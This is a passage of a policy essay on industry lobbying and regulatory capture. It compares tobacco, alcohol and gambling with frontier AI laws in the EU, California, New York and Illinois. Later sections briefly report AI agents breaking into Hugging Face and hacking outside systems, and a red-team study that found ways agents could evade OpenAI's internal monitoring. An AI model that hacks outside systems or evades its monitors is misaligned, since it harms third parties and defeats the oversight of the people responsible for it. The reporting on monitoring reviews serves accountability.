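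Snowdon also argues that a list of tactics cannot predict who wins, because companies use the same ones every time. When governments reject a health proposal, researchers tend to blame lobbying without checking for other reasons. One study of Australian proposals for pregnancy warnings on alcohol concluded that governments were more beholden to the industry than to the public, but it examined submissions from five industry groups and left out 87 from other people and organisations. Snowdon is right that this evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

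The table supports Snowdon here. Companies lobbied, sued and forecast economic damage whether they won or lost, and the outcome depended more on who could postpone the rule and who made the final decision than on these tactics. This fits his advice to study the incentives of politicians, officials and voters. But he goes too far in calling the research on tactics fatuous. It is useful for a health minister to know that an industry facing a ban will probably offer a voluntary code, even if that doesn't tell her whether the ban will pass.

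The paper does not name the institute's donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of the industries it discusses helped fund the work. Snowdon replies in effect that the other side is partisan too, and he has a point. Many researchers in this field openly campaign, and Reed and colleagues include staff of ASH, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and the Obesity Health Alliance. They disclose those affiliations, so readers can take them into account.

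The best reply to Snowdon is that two groups can use tactics with the same name but differ in money, openness and honesty. Phillip Gardiner, whose group sued to force the menthol ban, told The Examination: "They sent in 250,000 letters and our organization sent in one." But the companies' opponents sometimes have money too. Bloomberg's foundation paid Uruguay's legal costs in its dispute with Philip Morris.

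Concealment distinguishes the cases better. Cigarette makers used lawyers to hide research and publicly denied what they privately accepted. Gilmore and colleagues say that tobacco companies' programmes to prevent youth smoking, often run with governments, were really meant to fight regulation. Evaluations found that the programmes had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. Snowdon accepts that the suppression of evidence was the real scandal of tobacco, but says there is little or no evidence that food, alcohol and gambling companies did the same.

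That is a fair description of what is public about their products' harms, though no court has opened those industries' files as American courts opened the tobacco companies'. It is less fair as a general defence. The planners of MACH15 intended to credit the drinks companies' money to NIH, and consultants for Reynolds did not always disclose who they worked for when they campaigned against the menthol ban. Campaigners can also be faulted for hiding things. The contractor who largely chose the scientists for the US alcohol study sat on the board of an advocacy group, and officials discussed how to keep the study's documents from the public.

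False claims are harder to use as a test because both sides make bad forecasts. British bookmakers predicted far more shop closures than happened, and campaigners probably predicted too few. Forecasters are lying only if they know the forecast is wrong, and internal documents are probably the only evidence that would show this.

Gilmore and colleagues support keeping every affected industry out of policymaking, as Article 5.3 does for tobacco. Snowdon also objects to this proposal, arguing that it would produce badly drafted laws. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed to work with drug companies. Gilmore and colleagues would still let industry help implement policy, which meets part of his objection, but a government buying vaccines needs a manufacturer's advice before it has a policy. Even before this argument is settled, governments could require everyone who lobbies them,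 including charities and think tanks, to disclose their meetings and funding.

### The problem with famous cases

Researchers and journalists mostly study rules that people fought over in public, and the table has the same bias. Suppose companies oppose 100 rules. Governments quietly drop 30 and pass 50 after little argument. The other 20 lead to public fights, and the companies win 12 of them. Anyone who studies only the fights will conclude that companies win 60% of the time, when they won 42% overall. If governments had quietly dropped 60 rules and passed 20, the overall figure would be 72%. Nobody knows which example is closer to reality, because a rule that a ministry abandons before publishing it usually leaves little trace.

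The Irish alcohol law shows that the result can depend on which provisions a researcher picks. The labels alone look like a victory for the industry, but when the government deferred them, it had already brought most of the Act's other provisions into force. All nine rules in the table also come from English-speaking countries, and several are well documented only because of lawsuits or freedom of information requests. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* traces the complaint about evidence back to 1974, when Richard Posner wrote that empirical research on capture "has not been systematic".

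### The Irish labels and the test for capture

The tobacco files are the best evidence of an industry's intentions, but the Irish alcohol labels have the clearest record of a company's request followed by a government's decision. To identify capture, Carpenter and Moss first require a statement of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking this from statutes, and treats policy that serves an industry instead of a law's intent as a sign of capture. The Irish parliament voted for the labels in 2018, so by this standard they were in the public interest.

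Policy then moved away from that interest when the government added 27 months to the wait. Burke had passed on the industry's request for a delay and mentioned the lobbying in his letter. The tariff threat also mattered, but Carpenter and Moss require only that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, and according to the insiders, it did.

This can't yet be called capture, for two reasons. First, the 2018 Act gave the health minister the power to make the labelling regulations, and she used that power to change the date. A law that leaves so much to a minister makes lobbying easier and also makes it harder to show that she departed from the law's intent. Second, one deferral of one provision, however well documented, doesn't meet the definition, which requires a consistent or repeated shift. A second postponement, or a decision to abandon the labels for an EU warning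 that doesn't exist yet, would make the case for capture much stronger.

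## Companies and the first frontier AI laws, 2023–2026

OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials to discuss AI regulation in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. The fight over AI rules therefore began much earlier in the product's life than the fight over cigarettes, which companies had sold for decades before governments restricted them. The European Union (EU) and three American states have since passed laws for the most capable models. Companies lobbied over the content of these laws, and most of the rules are narrower than the strongest versions lawmakers considered.

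### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about how people use AI. Companies selling AI for a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency and human oversight. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, which can both screen applicants and write poems. By 2022 lawmakers were discussing whether to treat such models as high-risk regardless of how they were used.

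In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The paper also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after a freedom of information request. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 neither classed systems like GPT-3 as high-risk by themselves nor included the amendment.

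Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that put a model to a risky use. This makes some sense, since a developer can't foresee every use. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can't inspect how the developer trained it, so only the developer can meet some of the duties. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of policymakers. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful systems. A company can consistently support regulation while opposing a particular rule, but then its public statements are a poor guide to its lobbying.

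The Parliament's 2023 text put new obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and companies turned to national governments to remove them. Mistral, a French company founded that April, had 22 employees and a lobbyist, Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As a minister he had called for more regulation of AI. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models, and the German government adopted this argument. These details come from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. By its count, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. It also found that Meta had sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed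 changes.

France, Germany and Italy resisted the Parliament's version, and negotiators deleted most of it in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models still had some transparency duties. Stricter safety obligations applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and at the time GPT-4 was the only one.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls this capture. The companies' intent is clear, and the law moved towards what they wanted. The group's best evidence that the companies caused this shift is a post by Stanislas Polu, founder of the French start-up Dust, written after a dinner with President Macron. Polu was amazed that he could say something one week and see the state announce it the next. But founders can overrate their own influence, and ministers who wanted European rivals to the American companies had reason to resist the rules anyway.

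The final Act was weaker on general-purpose models than the Parliament's text but stronger than the Commission's 2021 proposal. It has also become stricter without amendment, because its computing threshold stayed fixed while models grew. Safety rules that applied to one model in 2023 now cover all the leading developers.

### The code of practice

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more specific code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

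Companies objected to drafts of the EU's AI Code of Practice. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Meta announced that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

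The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's complaint would be serious if the code bound companies to duties that lawmakers had rejected, but companies can decline to sign and prove that they comply with the law in another way. An important difference from the voluntary agreements on British cigarettes is that the code has a law behind it.

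On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on model developers. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

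### The postponed European rules

The EU has delayed a different part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties of general-purpose model developers kept their original dates.

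The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The record supports this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first AI Act standard only in October 2026. Until then, companies had no such standard to certify their products against.

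The industry had also campaigned to "simplify" the Act. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports as showing that the Commission adopted this call uncritically, and investigations which found that technology companies have outsized influence over the standards. Companies may therefore have helped to cause the delay, but this evidence concerns their influence over the content of the standards, not the timetable. Like the industry, the member states presented the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on its adoption.

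The companies did not get everything they wanted, as the new law also bans AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought time. Unlike the deferral of Ireland's alcohol labels, this deferral needed a vote in parliament. The result was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

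### California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that did not.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported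 the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it applied only to the largest models and ignored whether a company used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener that also applies only to the largest models, so his objection to regulating by size can't fully explain the veto. The main difference was that SB 53 replaced the first bill's duty of care with a duty to publish.

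New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models costing over $100 million to train | Mainly developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
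| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

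A fine of $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Under the European limit of 3% of annual revenue, the same company could owe $300 million. The state laws probably work more through publicity than through fines, because a published framework lets employees, journalists and courts compare what a company promised with what it did.

Companies' positions changed as the bills became narrower. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. Signing one voluntary code could then have satisfied both European and Californian law, which would have reduced paperwork but left California dependent on a document written in Brussels.

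The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that New York has opened registration for developers before its own law starts on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, so its veto and the narrower bills that followed delayed audits by about two years.

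Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the California veto alone is not enough to show capture. The governors of California and New York both moved policy in the industry's direction, and in New York the changes followed an industry campaign. But both governors were also weighing an unfamiliar risk against a large source of tax revenue, and each signed a law that many in the industry did not want.

### The attempt to override the states

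Many AI companies and investors have argued that 50 different state laws would be unworkable and that Congress should preempt them. Differing rules do place a real burden on companies, as they did with the Irish alcohol labels. However, Congress had no comparable safety law to replace the state laws, so preemption in 2025 would have left frontier developers with very few safety rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate first tied the ban to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican senators worried about child safety and musicians' rights had joined the Democrats in opposing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. Late that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual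 defence bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Birhane and colleagues say the order banned state AI regulation, but that overstates it, because a president can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws. Illinois passed its law anyway, and as of early December 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its own.

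### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a political group that supports lighter and more uniform AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta funded separate groups for state elections. While Hochul was considering the RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence other legislators even if the candidate wins.

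Some of the money for stricter rules also came from a company that those rules would bind. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group can have a good record without affecting the result if it backs candidates who would have won anyway. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

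### A count of influence tactics

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure influence on AI policy more systematically. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and disregarding existing laws, and grouped them into five categories. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The researchers collected the first 25 of the 100 articles while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common, in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth.

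Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected and in 3% of the Reuters articles. The first set was meant to test the list, not to represent the news, so the Reuters figure better reflects what the press reports. It is still a poor measure of how much lobbying happens, because most lobbying is private. The search also kept only articles whose titles contained certain words, including "antitrust", "rule" and the names of large companies, which probably helps explain why breaking or stretching the law was one of the most frequent categories.

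Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. Exact matches are hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, but complete disagreement on a third of the articles suggests that the categories are hard to apply. The total of 249 depends on how the researchers settled their differences in discussion.

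Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure any effect on laws, and the research team says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that it cannot draw a causal link. Many of the mechanisms they describe would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that exaggerates its product's abilities or complains of unfair rules may be trying to influence policy, but this does not show that any regulator serves the company.

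In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies flood regulators with technical information, which is one way they might dominate them. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. Business comments contained less evidence than most others. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

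This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues note that companies have other advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. The study's business category includes every kind of firm that commented, so the result may not hold for frontier developers.

### Companies that warn about their own product

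Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics say such warnings make the technology sound powerful and help large companies obtain rules that keep out smaller ones. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

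Philip Morris had supported the 2009 tobacco law partly for reasons of that kind, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it fits the American state laws badly. The 2009 law put costs on every cigarette maker, while the main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million. A start-up below that threshold gains an advantage over Anthropic. Supporting such laws could still improve a company's reputation with customers and officials.

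The companies also differ from one another more than cigarette makers did when they agreed on a joint response in 1953.

| Company | SB 1047 | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favoured it | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| xAI | Musk, its owner, supported it | Signed the safety chapter only |

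On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

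A delay like this costs a company money in a competitive market, and the tobacco, alcohol and gambling cases include nothing closely similar. The benefit is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the company can end the delay at any time.

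### Who holds the evidence

Most evidence about the risks of frontier models comes from tests that the developers run themselves. They have the models, the computing power and the usage records, and they decide what to publish. Bookmakers had similar control over British gambling data. Outside researchers can test released models, but not those that a company uses only internally.

Companies also fund much of the academic work. In *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, Jones and Sunderland (2025), staff of the campaign group Issue One, cite a 2021 Reuters investigation which found that Google's reviewers had asked for changes to at least three AI papers by its own researchers so that they would not show its technology in a negative light. This is evidence of control over employees' work, which most companies exercise to some degree, and weaker evidence of control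 over universities. Jones and Sunderland also list congressional fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation of a Facebook co-founder. This example supports their case poorly, because the foundation has funded a lot of research on the dangers of AI. Birhane and colleagues criticised the industry in a paper presented at a conference that, they report, has technology companies as major sponsors.

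Some developers let outsiders check their claims. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

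METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might teach people how to evade the monitoring, but readers of the public report got a more favourable picture than the reviewers did.

The same month, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers had spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its own AI agents, and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

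Both companies accepted criticism that they could have avoided by refusing access. A less confident or less careful developer might refuse, so the published reviews may cover the companies with the least to hide. The European Commission's new powers and the Illinois audits do not require a developer's consent, though the Commission's evaluation unit is small.

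## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

After vetoing California's first frontier AI bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on regulating the technology. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It compared AI with tobacco, oil and the early internet. It used tobacco mainly for lessons about evidence, and cautioned that AI companies may not share the tobacco companies' motives.

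### How frontier AI differs from tobacco

By 1954 researchers could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer. Some AI harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, are also well documented, but much of what people fear from frontier models has not happened. For regulators, a few years without these feared harms are only weak evidence that they won't happen. If AI carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 95% chance of five years without one.

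Oil is a closer comparison here. According to Bommasani and colleagues, ExxonMobil's scientists projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers should accept simulations and stress tests as evidence before harm occurs. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a death rate, and more likely to be wrong. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) accepts that nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but argues that a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. That inference is reasonable, though it extrapolates from very few incidents.

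A mistaken AI rule could also do more harm than a mistaken tobacco rule. If plain packaging had failed, Australian smokers would only have had plainer packs. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a rule that delayed such cures would lead to more deaths. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but even a much smaller benefit would give AI companies a better argument against regulation than cigarette makers ever had. That argument applies mainly to rules that slow development, and much less to testing and disclosure rules.

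AI companies also admit more about the risks of their products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have a legal reason to list risks in a prospectus, because investors can sue over any they omit. A company can also admit a general danger without acting on a specific one. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

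Governments treat frontier AI as strategically important. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on federal review of frontier models because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Nobody opposed the menthol ban on the grounds that it would help China overtake American cigarette makers.

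AI also changes much faster than cigarettes, wine or roulette. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading developers. Ireland's warning labels will still make sense if they arrive ten years after the law, but an AI rule delayed that long might describe systems nobody uses any more, so delaying it could have the same effect as defeating it.

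### What frontier AI has in common with tobacco

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, as cigarette makers did about smoke and bookmakers about their machines. A few companies also stand to gain enormously (Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu), while any harm would fall on people everywhere. Olson's argument about small groups therefore applies to AI.

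Frontier AI companies have allies, including investors and the firms that sell them chips and computing power. Birhane and colleagues add that governments depend on the largest technology companies for infrastructure and count on AI for economic growth. They also cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles on AI in which company representatives were the most quoted people and nobody from civil society was among the top 25. Opponents of regulation make familiar arguments too, warning that jobs will leave, foreign rivals will win and innovation will stop. Any of these warnings could be true of a particular rule, so each needs checking, as the bookmakers' forecast of shop closures did.

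Bommasani and colleagues draw three main lessons from tobacco. First, companies with private knowledge of a product's risks can distort public understanding for decades unless the law makes them disclose what they know. Second, disclosures also need independent verification, because tobacco companies created doubt even about published evidence. Third, lawsuits are an expensive substitute for early transparency. The evidence came out after a long public health crisis, and the 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

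### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives use a new tactic when they talk about machines ending civilisation. On this account, such talk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies look like the only people able to control the danger.

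Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. That September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and praised voluntary American rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

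The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory but doesn't establish it. The better-documented pressure on the AI Act came from national governments that wanted European companies to compete. The Act also kept its rules on discriminatory hiring tools, although lawmakers later postponed them. And the companies' warnings have helped produce state laws that bind those same companies. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that executives probably just noticed that the story worked.

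His argument about attention is stronger. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophic harm and do little about biased software. Legislators need separate rules for harms that are already happening, and shouldn't accept work on one kind of harm as a reason to neglect the other.

### Require disclosure before lawsuits force it

Cigarette companies documented carcinogens in smoke more than forty years before the public saw their files. An AI law could require large developers to give a regulator their risk findings as they produce them, including findings about models they use only internally. SB 53 already requires a published safety framework and incident reports.

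The tobacco case suggests two further provisions. Tobacco companies could mislead people with accurate studies by publishing only the favourable ones, so AI developers should have to register each major risk test before running it and report every result. Tobacco lawyers also hid research by classifying it as legal work, so the reporting requirement should cover test results no matter who commissioned them.

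A company that must disclose its safety test results has a reason not to run the tests. A cautious lawyer will advise against any test whose results can only cause trouble. The law would therefore have to require a minimum set of tests and let the regulator add to it. Publishing the full results could also teach people how to misuse a model, so the regulator might see everything and the public a summary. Bommasani and colleagues think careful developers would gain from disclosure, because publishing verified safety practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

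Dickinson opposes any special laws for new technologies. He argues that general law on injury and fraud can handle AI, and that special laws protect the largest firms and go out of date. General law did eventually work against tobacco companies, but only after millions of people had died, and a court can do little about a catastrophe that has already happened.

### Pay for independent testing with a levy

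British gambling companies chose how much to give for research until a compulsory levy began in 2025. The planners of the MACH15 alcohol trial courted the drinks industry because they needed its money. A levy on frontier developers would remove this dependence on voluntary industry funding. If the largest developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. A public body would choose the testers and the questions. Gilmore and colleagues support such funds, provided companies cannot influence the research or claim credit for it.

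The British gambling levy pays researchers but does not give them the operators' data, so an AI law would need to give testers access to the models as well as money. Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so it could withdraw.

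David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, calls a regulator for the industry "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for their queues. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval while China adopted no such constraint. This is a strong objection to a regulator that starts work only when a model is finished. Testers who can follow a model through training would have much less left to do at the end. They would still need to be skilled, and developers can pay skilled testers far more than most governments can.

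### Write start dates and default rules into the statute

Ministers could delay the British gambling levy and the Irish alcohol labels because the law left the timing to them. If a legislature puts the start date in the statute, opponents need a public vote to move it. They may still win, as supporters of postponing the EU's rules on high-risk AI did, but legislators then have to defend the delay.

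The EU postponed those rules partly because the technical standards were late. A default rule would deal with this problem. For example, the statute could require developers to pass an independent audit against their own published safety framework if no official standard exists by the start date. Companies would then have a reason to want the standard finished, whereas under the EU's original arrangement a missing standard was an argument for more time.

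Fixed rules go out of date, though. An article in Lawfare notes that many bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may miss future models. Bommasani and colleagues note that building a model of a given ability now takes less computing power than it used to, so a threshold set in computing power could exempt newer models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The statute could fix the duty and the date and let an agency revise the technical definitions, with each definition in force until it is replaced.

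Another option is a sunset clause, which ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. Scotland's minimum price law has one, and it helped the law survive in court. But a sunset clause would also suit an industry that is good at causing delay, which could end the rule by delaying its renewal.

### Publish contacts and limit job moves

Campaigners needed freedom of information requests to learn who had met ministers about Irish alcohol labels and Australian gambling advertisements. An AI law could require officials to publish a record of each meeting with a developer within a month, along with any documents the developer submitted. It could also require lobbyists and expert witnesses to declare who pays them, since officials reviewing the menthol ban could not always tell. The effect might be modest, since published letters and diaries did not change the outcome in Ireland or Australia.

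Job moves between government and industry are a second channel of influence. Within two years of leaving the French government, Cédric O was lobbying on the AI Act for Mistral, in which he also became a shareholder. A two-year ban on former ministers and senior officials lobbying their old colleagues would have covered most of that campaign.

A stricter ban on moving between government and industry could do more harm than good, because few people understand frontier models and most of them work for developers. An engineer who could never return to industry might not take a government job at all, and the European unit that evaluates models is already small. A narrower rule would let people move but keep them away from decisions about a recent employer.

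Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty goes further, and Gilmore and colleagues would extend it to other industries because they think the product only determines the scale of the harm. But Article 5.3 is based on the view that the industry's interests can never be reconciled with the public's, which is harder to argue for AI. A cigarette maker loses its business if people stop smoking, while an AI company can make money from a safe model.

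Full exclusion would also be hard to carry out. Epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette company's help, but outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Governments couldn't simply turn to universities instead, because a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many academics too. Birhane and colleagues describe industry-sponsored doctoral programmes and academics who hold paid posts at technology companies.

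Partly excluding companies is more workable. Developers would have to answer written questions, and officials would publish the answers, but no company would sit on a body that drafts rules or chooses tests. The EU tried something close to this when independent experts drafted its code of practice with comments from companies. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. Companies can therefore still influence a draft when they are kept off the drafting group, but this approach leaves a written record of what they asked for.

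### Treat voluntary commitments as temporary

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, among other controls. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start".

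British cigarette makers made similar promises in 1971, and health warnings did not become compulsory for another 20 years. A legislature can accept a promise and set a date on which a legal duty replaces it. SB 53 already requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Companies may promise less if they expect their promises to become legally binding, but the threat of a law can also lead them to promise more. British gambling companies offered to raise their contributions after ministers warned of a levy.

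### The antitrust dispute

Competition limits how much restraint a company will show on its own. Suppose a six-month slowdown would cost a developer $10 billion if its rivals carried on and took its customers, but $1 billion if every developer slowed down. The developers might all prefer a joint slowdown, but none would want to go first. They could solve the problem with an agreement, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

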